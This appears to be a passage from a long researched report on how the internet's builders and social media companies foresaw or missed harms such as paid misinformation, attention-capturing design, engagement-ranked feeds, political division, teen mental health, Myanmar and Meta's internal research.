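In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than a hundred websites about American politics, many of them full of invented stories. *Wired* reported that one teenager had earned nearly $16,000 in four months, in a country where the average monthly salary was $371. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, says in the Benton Institute's *Berners-Lee, Father of the Web, Confronts His Creation* that these publishers did not care who won the election. Google's advertising system paid them for clicks, and they learned which headlines attracted clicks.

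Zuckerman suggests alternatives in an interview carried by the radio station WUWM, *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'* (2014). He says he would happily pay $5 a year for Twitter, and mentions payments of a fraction of a cent per article. These would reduce the incentive to publish clickbait but would not stop people who spread falsehoods out of conviction or for a political cause.

### What the builders expected

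Cerf anticipated false content, at least by the time the public came online. *Truth and the Internet* (Cerf, 1998), a one-page essay, calls the internet a powerful agent of freedom that can deliver misinformation "with equal ease". Cerf saw no prospect of a filter that could separate truth from fiction. He wrote that "we have but one tool to apply: critical thinking", and that schools should teach it. Four years later, *The Internet is for Everyone* (Cerf, 2002) called for keeping the network "unrestricted, unfettered and unregulated", and for people to develop tools to combat and punish abuse.

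In a later essay, *Internet pioneer Vint Cerf on what we need to do*, Cerf recalls that he and Kahn had not envisioned people using the network for theft and fraud. He was describing the 1970s, when universities were the network's main users, so this does not contradict what he wrote in 1998. He also told an interviewer quoted by the Internet Hall of Fame that it would not be honest to claim that the designers had no idea what they had done.

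In a July 1996 interview, which appears in MIT Technology Review's *Click "Oh yeah?"* (2005), Berners-Lee proposed a browser button labelled "Oh, yeah?". A reader who doubted a page could click it, and the browser would request evidence, such as a digital signature, that the page came from its stated author. He thought links would solve the problem of junk. Good pages would link to other good pages, a page that linked to rubbish would lose standing, and readers would abandon a search engine that gave them garbage.

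The major browsers never added the button. It would have exposed a site impersonating a newspaper, but a website in Veles could have truthfully signed the stories it invented. The theory about links was better, and Google built a successful search engine on a similar idea. But the theory assumed that people would reach pages by following links chosen by careful authors. Later, many people got their news from feeds that companies ranked by predicted engagement.

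By 2017 Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, placed much of the blame for false information on the business model of social media sites and search engines. Berners-Lee (2017) explains in *3 dark trends that could destroy the web* that these sites earn more when people click, so they show people what they are likely to click on, and surprising falsehoods do well. In 2019 he sorted the web's problems into three groups: malicious acts, designs that create perverse incentives, and unintended results of well-meant design. According to Fortune (2019), he put advertising that rewards misinformation in the second group rather than the third.

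### The early warnings

In February 1995, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking a hacker across the network in the 1980s, wrote an article in *Newsweek* criticizing optimism about the internet. He called the internet a "wasteland of unfiltered data" without editors or critics. When he looked up the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he got hundreds of files, including a biography by a schoolchild and a game that did not work, but no answer. He was right that readers would struggle to tell good sources from bad, but wrong about much else. He scoffed at the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, and he did not foresee that better search engines would make his question about Trafalgar easy to answer.

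Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT argue in *Electronic Communities* (1997), first presented in 1996, that the internet greatly increases the number of people someone can reach, but not the number that person has time for. Neighbours in a town are a mixed group because living nearby brings them together. Online, people can choose their contacts, and if they prefer people like themselves, their contacts will be less varied.

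Their simplest example has twelve people with three interests, four people to each interest. When they talk only to those nearby, people with different interests mix, and the average similarity between what any two of them know is 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once each can reach all the others but still has time for only a few, they talk only to people who share their interest. Each person then has the same knowledge as three of the other eleven and none in common with the rest, so the average falls to 3/11, or 0.27.

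Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also expected scattered groups, including militias, to find each other online and become more extreme. They stressed that none of this was inevitable, since people who prefer variety would use the same tools to mix more. The paper is hard to refute because it allows for either outcome. Its main gap is that it treats people as choosing their own contacts, and leaves out companies that choose for them in order to sell advertising. It also deals with what people know in common and does not account for false beliefs.

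The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the concern to democracy in his 2001 book *Republic.com*. He feared that people would filter their news into a "Daily Me" containing only what they already agreed with. Experiments had shown that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they discuss an issue, so this filtering could drive citizens apart.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), using American data mostly from 2009. They calculated the share of conservatives among a typical conservative's fellow readers and subtracted the share of conservatives among a typical liberal's. The gap would be 0 percentage points if everyone read the same things and 100 if conservatives and liberals read nothing in common.

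| Setting | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |

People reading news online shared sites with a more politically mixed group than they met at home, because most visited large, mainstream sites. Sunstein had overestimated how much effort people would put into avoiding the other side. His prediction was more accurate for social media. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) found considerable segregation among American users in 2020. Most stories that fact-checkers had rated false circulated among a heavily conservative audience.

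### How far false news spreads

The best-known evidence that the problem is severe is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It traced the spread on Twitter, between 2006 and 2017, of stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated true or false. The data covered about 126,000 chains of retweets involving some 3 million people. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. False stories also tended to be more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

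Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that are already attracting attention, so this comparison leaves out the many dull, accurate reports. The team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on a separate sample of stories chosen without the fact-checkers, and got similar results. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that true and false chains of the same size had nearly the same shape. False news seems to spread the same way as true news, but more readily.

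In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) measured how much false news ordinary people saw. They matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to registered voters and examined the political links in their feeds. About 5 percent of all these links came from known fake news sites, but the average voter's share was only about 1 percent, because 1 percent of the voters accounted for 80 percent of the exposure. Sharing was even more concentrated, with 0.1 percent of the voters, or about 16 people, making nearly 80 percent of the shares.

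Sixteen people is a small basis for a general claim, but a much larger study of the 2020 election, *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov et al., 2024), found nearly the same pattern. It found that 2,107 of 664,391 voters had shared 80 percent of the links to fake news sites. About one voter in twenty on Twitter followed at least one of these sharers.

Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed this research and concluded that public debate often exaggerates the problem. They argue that most people see little false or inflammatory content, that those who see a lot usually sought it out, and that the evidence does not support blaming social media for broad trends such as polarisation. They also object to citing large numbers without a total for comparison. For example, Facebook estimated in 2017 that posts from a Russian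 propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans, but its own figures put these posts at about one in every 23,000 items in people's feeds.

The review is persuasive about averages in the United States and western Europe. But Budak and colleagues say that the worst harm happens at the extremes, and that there is far too little research on other countries. The riots in England in the summer of 2024 caused harm that an average would miss. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, people online gave him a false name and called him an asylum seeker, though he was born in Cardiff. Crowds attacked a mosque in Southport and, days later, a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham. The false story was not the only cause, but it directed the anger at people who had nothing to do with the crime.

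The size of the problem also depends on what counts as misinformation. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, 2024) examines links about vaccines that Americans saw in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false got 8.7 million views, 0.3 percent of the total. A single *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination got almost 55 million. The story was accurate, but its headline suggested a causal connection that nobody had established. Combining experiments with view counts, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged content of this kind reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. Their findings are compatible with the review Watts co-wrote with Budak, and together the two papers suggest that researchers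 who count only fake news sites are measuring a small part of the problem.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, 2025) combined experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news, and they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. This is encouraging for Cerf's reliance on critical thinking, although people in an experiment pay attention to accuracy because they are asked to. R Street Institute's *The Great War Part 4* (2021) calls Cerf's optimism understandable for its time but argues that encouraging critical thinking is not enough.

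For *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), Science Feedback searched for topics that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and sampled the resulting posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It judged about 20 percent of the posts on TikTok to be false or misleading, compared with 13 percent on Facebook and 2 percent on LinkedIn. These rates are far above the American ones, mainly because of how the posts were chosen. They describe what someone would find by searching for those topics, not what appears in a typical feed.

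Corrections slow the spread of false information, but they usually come late. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write notes that appear under misleading posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that a note cut later reposts by nearly half. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only a little more than a tenth, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

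Khoo is much more pessimistic and links disinformation to trust in the news, which is at or near a record low in many countries. In the United States, at least, much of that decline came before the web could have caused it. Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and 53 percent in 1997, when most households were not yet online.

### Which part was unforeseen

The false content was the easiest part of the problem to predict. Stoll complained about it in 1995, Berners-Lee proposed a remedy in 1996, and Cerf described it plainly in 1998. The internet's builders went ahead because they thought that the benefits of open publishing outweighed the harm and that readers would cope. They expected the harm, discussed it in public, and concealed nothing.

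The internet's scale was harder to foresee in the 1970s, but not by the time it mattered. In 2002, Cerf predicted that the internet would have more than a billion users by the end of 2005, and he was very close. Nobody seems to have predicted that a few thousand people would supply most of the misinformation. The early critics worried instead about ordinary citizens drifting into separate worlds.

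The business that paid for false stories is the harm most likely to have been a real surprise, though there were warning signs. The *Sun* had profited from a hoax in 1835. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". They were worried about skewed search results and did not mention strangers inventing news for a share of the revenue. That required a new automatic system that paid almost any website by the view or click without anyone reading it. But Tripod's trouble with the car company had revealed the basic problem years earlier, so this harm fits best among those the makers could have discovered but did not look for.

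*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, presents the internet as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to change once it is widely used. The dilemma applies to the packet network and email, but it applies less to advertising, because a company can change whom it pays without rebuilding the internet. In November 2016, within a week of the American election, Google announced that it would bar sites that misrepresented themselves from its advertising network.

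The change did not end the payments. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024), Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues found that ads from a wide range of companies still appeared on misinformation sites, and that companies using automated advertising platforms were much more likely to have ads there. Many of the executives they surveyed did not know that their own companies' ads appeared on these sites.

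## How social media feeds came to capture attention

Advertising also pays for social media, and a company like Facebook earns more the longer people stay and the more often they come back. Attention capture is product design that gets people to spend more time than they would choose on reflection. Long hours alone don't prove attention capture, since someone can spend a whole evening reading a novel and be glad they did.

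Economists have tried to measure how much people use social media beyond what they want. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some to cut back for three weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their own use. The first group kept using their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests that habit had contributed to their use. The second group cut back by 16 percent without being paid, which suggests they had been using their phones more than they wanted. The economists estimated from these results that poor self-control accounts for 31 percent of social media use. That figure depends on their model, and it implies that most of the time people spend on social media is time they want to spend there.

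### What the designers wanted

Several features that now hold people's attention began as small conveniences. In 2006, a reader who reached the bottom of a web page had to click for the next one. The designer Aza Raskin invented infinite scroll, which loads more material automatically. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he explains that someone who keeps scrolling hasn't yet found what they want, so asking them to click is a pointless interruption. He recommended the idea to Google and Twitter as a better interface. But the click had also given readers a natural place to stop, and Raskin says he didn't foresee how companies competing for attention would use his invention.

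He now estimates the time lost, from memory, at roughly half a million human lifetimes a month. At 80 years each, that is about 350 billion hours, or 2.3 hours a day for each of some 5 billion users. Surveys find that the average user spends about that long on social media in total, so his estimate counts all of that time as wasted.

Autoplay removes the same stopping point from video. Netflix began starting the next episode automatically in 2012, and Facebook began playing videos as people scrolled past them in 2013. In a small experiment with 76 Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched significantly less when they switched autoplay off.

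Facebook's Like button began as a way to reduce repetitive comments. Leah Pearlman, a product manager, had noticed that posts were filling up with near-identical comments saying "I like this". According to The Ringer's *How the Like Button Took Over the Internet* (2017), a small team built an "Awesome button" overnight in 2007, but Mark Zuckerberg withheld final approval until 2009. Justin Rosenstein, an engineer on the team, told Alphr's *The inventor of the Facebook Like* that he hoped to make positivity "the path of least resistance". Liedtke (2025), in *The Like button almost didn’t make it onto Facebook*, includes Bob Goodson's rough sketch of a similar button from May 2005, and IMD's *An unlikely icon* concludes after three years of research that it is hard to say who deserves the credit.

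Likes soon also helped Facebook decide which posts to show and which advertisements to sell. They gave the company a reason to send notifications, which bring people back to see who has responded. Facebook changed the notification icon from blue to a more alarming red, according to Rough Type's *What they have wrought*. On phones, people could also pull down on the screen to check for anything new. Longreads reports that Loren Brichter, who created that gesture, says he never meant it to be addictive.

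Twitter users who wanted to repeat someone's post used to copy it, paste it and type "RT" in front. In 2009, a team led by Chris Wetherell replaced this with the retweet button. In BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*, Wetherell recalls hoping that the button would help people from underrepresented communities to be heard. The team talked about earthquakes and other emergencies in which news needs to travel fast. He says the question of what people would actually share came up only two or three times.

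When users had to copy and paste a post to repeat it, they had to look at it again first. In 2014 Wetherell watched people in Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, spread false claims faster than their targets could answer. Retweets made up 69 percent of 316,669 Gamergate tweets over three days, although that figure means little without a comparable one for ordinary topics. Facebook had already added its own share button for phones in 2012, eight days after the American election.

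Wetherell told BuzzFeed that the team had perhaps handed a four-year-old a loaded weapon. The BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* reports that he said nobody at Twitter anticipated the effect. That is probably true, but on the scale of foresight this is a harm that the makers could have found and did not look for. Road planners had made a similar mistake when they made driving faster and assumed that people would drive no more than before. Twitter made sharing much easier and gave little thought to how much more people would share, or what they would share.

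### How a feed ranks posts

At first, Facebook and Twitter showed posts roughly in the order people wrote them. As people followed more accounts, they missed most of what those accounts posted. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Companies therefore had a good reason to rank posts, but they had to decide what to put first.

Most chose engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, react, comment or share. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company might want its users to be satisfied for years, but it can't measure how one post contributes to that. It can measure at once whether someone clicked. The score for each post is roughly:

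score = closeness × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …)

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take one kind of action, such as liking the post or commenting on it. Software learns to predict these probabilities from how similar users have responded to similar posts. Each *w* is the number of points that the company's engineers assign to that action by hand. The closeness term gives more weight to people the user knows well.

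In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights it used to rank posts, to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then the head of its News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company wanted to show more posts from friends and family that started conversations. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 show that it also wanted to reverse a fall in engagement. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that people had been liking, commenting and resharing less, and that Facebook chose the new weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they valued, but apparently not about the content of posts.

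A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a comment of at least about five words 30. Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's photo of a new baby and another friend's angry post about parking:

| Action | Points | Baby photo: chance | Baby photo: score | Parking post: chance | Parking post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
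| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Longer comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | | 1.79 |

The user is five times as likely to like the baby photo, but the parking post scores more than twice as high and appears first. A comment counts as much as 30 likes, and the formula gives an insult as many points as congratulations. Adjusting for closeness helps only a little. Facebook multiplied the score by 0.5 for posts from members of the same group and by 0.3 for posts from strangers. The parking post would score 0.90 if it came from a fellow group member, still above the baby photo, but 0.54 if it came from a stranger, which would put it below.

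In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort and so showed a stronger response. Employees who worked on platform safety worried that this would amplify anger, but managers only sometimes acted on their concerns, as Nieman Lab (2021) reports.

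In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero and that of a reshare to 1.5. According to a planning document quoted by Metz, staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend publicly. If every reaction to the parking post were angry and comments still earned 30 points, its score would fall only from 1.79 to about 1.56. Narayanan suspects that divisive posts may have gained from the change, because comments counted for so much more than anything else.

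### What Facebook learned about the 2018 change

An internal note from 2019 found that the new weights had raised revenue, the number of daily users and the time people spent on their feeds. But a memo from November 2018 had already reported that posts linking to news sites got more clicks when the comments were negative. Its author warned that some publishers would take advantage of this.

In April 2019 another note reported complaints from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. The complaint is consistent with the formula and with Facebook's own analysis, although parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested several versions before launch and that the change was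 not radical. Whatever Facebook expected in January 2018, it had evidence of the problem within a year, but the public didn't learn the details until 2021.

Ordinary product testing would probably have missed much of this. Companies show a new version to a random group of users for a few days or weeks and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Narayanan points out that these short tests miss slow effects. When Facebook ran an unusually long test, it found that sending more notifications increased use at first but reduced it over a year. Such tests also can't detect harms that spread to everyone, such as damage to a country's politics, because the comparison group is affected too.

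Changing how a feed ranks content can replace one problem with another. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and its pages filled with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to expected viewing time, which penalises videos that people abandon but rewards anything that keeps them watching.

### Who saw it coming

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon foresaw part of this long before Facebook existed. In a 1971 essay, he wrote that information consumes the attention of those who receive it, so a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". He wanted information systems to save people's attention by filtering what reached them. He was right that attention would be scarce, but he did not predict that companies would build filters to use up as much of it as they could.

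In the 1990s B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford, began studying how computers could change what people think and do, a field he called persuasive technology. A more specific warning than earlier ones came in May 1999, when Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* in the magazine of the main American society for computing. They argued that designers were responsible for every outcome they could reasonably predict. They also proposed a golden rule, that designers should never try to persuade people of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. The field was well known in Silicon Valley, and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had been one of Fogg's students.

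Some social media designers now restrict or regret their own use of technology. Pearlman installed software that replaces her Facebook feed with a quotation, and hired someone to manage her page. Rosenstein had an assistant set up parental controls to stop him from downloading apps to his phone, according to The Guardian's *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (2017). Brichter regrets the time his phone takes from his children. These accounts are fairly good evidence that the products are hard to resist, but weaker evidence of what the designers expected, since they were recalling decisions made up to a decade earlier.

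Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, told an audience in November 2017 that the people who built Facebook had asked how to consume as much of users' time and conscious attention as possible. Likes and comments gave people a small reward that led them to post more, which Parker called exploiting a weakness in human psychology. The founders "understood this consciously", he said, "and we did it anyway". Garassini (2017) reports that Parker by then described himself as a conscientious objector to social media.

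The founders most likely sought attention deliberately but did not know what getting so much of it would do. Parker's statement, taken literally, would put attention capture among the harms that makers knew about and kept quiet, but in the same interview he said that he had not really understood what would happen when a network grew to a billion people or more. He had also stepped down as president in 2005, four years before the Like button appeared, so he had no part in running the company when it adopted most of these features. Pearlman's story about tidying up comments is compatible with the founders seeking attention, because a company can keep a feature for a different reason than the designer had for proposing it.

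### What happens when people leave Facebook

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran an experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) to test whether social media makes people unhappy. Comparing heavy and light users couldn't show this, because unhappy people may use social media more. Before the November 2018 midterm elections, the economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to stop using it for four weeks. About 61 percent named a sum below $102. The economists chose some of these people at random, paid them to stop, and compared them with the rest of that group.

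People who were paid to stop using Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family and watching television. They knew less about the news, and their political opinions became less polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Many still used Facebook less after the payments ended.

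Later studies found similar or smaller effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment run in France during the 2022 presidential election. It combines the result with earlier ones and estimates that leaving Facebook improves well-being by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Volunteers in these studies know whether they have left Facebook, so some may report feeling better because they expect to.

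*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. This was possible because Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, when students at many of them were already answering a regular national health survey. Getting Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The evidence suggested that this happened because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

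That version of Facebook had no Like button, infinite scroll or engagement ranking, so those features can't have caused the harm the study found. Removing them would not necessarily prevent it.

Both designs also omit what happens when everyone leaves together, which matters for policy. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* that it is very hard to leave Facebook if all your friends are there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues put a price on this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using a sample of more than 1,000 American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept it, but would have paid $28 for nearly everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. Each student who uses TikTok makes it harder for the others to stay off it.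 This is an externality like the varnish fumes, except that the people who cause it also suffer from it.

### Whether ranking divides people politically

Angry political posts get more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, examined 2.7 million posts by American politicians and news organisations and found that each extra word about the opposing side was associated with 67 percent higher odds of a share. This correlation does not show whether the ranking system promotes hostile posts or people choose to follow hostile accounts.

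Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed a study to separate the two. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system had chosen for each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that each person followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. The published version gives these differences between the ranked tweets and the newest ones:

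| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | –0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets: political tweets only | –0.18 |

Ranking tweets by engagement amplified anger beyond what people's choice of accounts explains, and users did not want the political tweets it selected. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want on political topics, though for tweets in general, ranking by engagement matched what users wanted slightly better than showing the newest first.

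Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking feeds this way would make them more pleasant but might also make them more one-sided.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the mismatch arises. The study compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking system promoted tended to go against them (–0.15). People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but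 they often replied to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is plausible but not yet proven, because only 149 participants supplied usable data on their engagement.

None of this establishes that ranking changes people's politics for long. The largest tests took place around the 2020 American election, when outside academics worked with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram:

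- Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the material that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable change in eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.
- Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first, in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports. Their political attitudes did not detectably change over three months.
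- A third experiment removed reshared posts, again with no detectable effect on attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

These careful studies are strong evidence against the idea that a quick change to the feed would calm a divided country. But each changed the feeds of only a small share of users for a few months near the end of a bitter campaign, while politicians and publishers kept writing for the old formula. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook was also using emergency measures against misinformation for part of that time, so its standard feed differed somewhat from usual.

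Two later experiments did find effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), they report that turning ranking on made people's views on several issues more conservative, but turning it off did not reverse the change, partly because people kept following activists they had found through the ranked feed. This might explain why the 2020 studies found so little, since they all started with people who had used ranked feeds for years. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move especially hostile political posts down the feeds of about 1,250 X users. After ten days, participants felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

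Piccardi's method didn't need X's permission, which matters because companies have made research harder. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that companies had begun to let outside researchers use internal data when he co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017. But Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its main public research tool in 2024.

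### The dispute over teenagers

The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause.

The timing fits, because most teenagers got smartphones and Instagram in the early 2010s. Several other countries also saw similar increases. Girls use visual social media more than boys do, and their mental health worsened more by several measures. In Britain, girls who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as those who spent none. Haidt also argues that social media harms teenagers as a group. A girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, so an experiment that removes one teenager at a time may find no benefit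 even if they would all be better off quitting together. Evidence from Bursztyn and colleagues gives this argument some support.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and found small effects, mixed results or no effect. She wrote that studies following the same teenagers over time tend to suggest that those who already have problems use social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television, and that the link is several times stronger when only girls and social media are considered.

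Part of the disagreement is about what a small average effect means. If mental health follows a bell curve and 12 percent of girls are past some threshold for depression, worsening everyone's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, the effect of social media in the college study, raises that share to almost 14 percent. Across a whole country that is a great many girls, much as lead lowered each child's IQ by only a few points but did enormous damage in total. But to raise the share from 12 to 29 percent, the average would have to worsen by about 0.6 standard deviations, seven times as much. The best causal estimate therefore supports the claim that social media does real harm, but explains only a small part of the increase. Haidt can reply that today's apps are more absorbing than the Facebook of 2005 and that younger teenagers are more vulnerable than college students, which are reasonable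 guesses but not measurements.

Recent studies disagree about whether heavier social media use leads to depressive symptoms. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children from about the age of 10. When a child's use rose above their own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while symptoms did not predict later use. The effect was small, but it contradicts Odgers on the direction of cause. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester for three school years. They reported in early 2026 that heavier use did not predict more symptoms the following year for either boys or girls. Both studies rely on teenagers' own reports of how long they spend online, which are often wrong.

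The national trend has also changed direction. Among American adolescents of both sexes, the rate of major depressive episodes fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, though few had given up social media. The pandemic probably inflated the 2021 figure, but the fall is hard to explain with any theory that relies mainly on timing.

A better test would change the habits of a whole group of friends at once. In January 2026 Amy Orben and Dan Lewer announced a trial that limits social media use for entire school year groups, with about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, England. Meta also studied its young users privately, and court cases have since made some of that work public.

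### Myanmar

The gravest harm linked to social media ranking happened in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began driving the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. In 2018 the investigators reported that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and the company admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

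The effect of Facebook's ranking is hard to separate from other causes. The army had hundreds of people secretly running popular pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, and many users would have seen those posts in any kind of feed. The expulsions also began five months before Facebook changed its ranking weights in January 2018, so the new weights can't have caused them. But Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement, and Amnesty International argued in 2022 that this had actively amplified incitement. A formula based on friendship also suited Myanmar badly. Ethan Zuckerman, the inventor of the pop-up ad, told Metz that people there use Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network.

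David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, foresaw the danger. In May 2015, more than two years before the expulsions, he told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He had identified the mechanism, and he told people who could have acted on it. According to a Reuters investigation, Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. By August 2018 it had about 60.

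## What Meta knew about harm to young users, and the court cases of 2026

Designers who regretted their work on social media mostly talked about what they had failed to foresee. From 2021, journalists, legislators and lawyers asked what Meta had learned from its own research and why it had kept the results private.

### The research that came out in 2021

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal studies that Frances Haugen had copied before she left Facebook. Instagram's researchers had been asking teenagers how the app affected them, using surveys, focus groups and diaries. They wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

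Facebook answered that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If a third of all girls felt that way, for example, the figure would be about one in nine of all girls. On 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. The company added that some findings came from as few as 40 teenagers.

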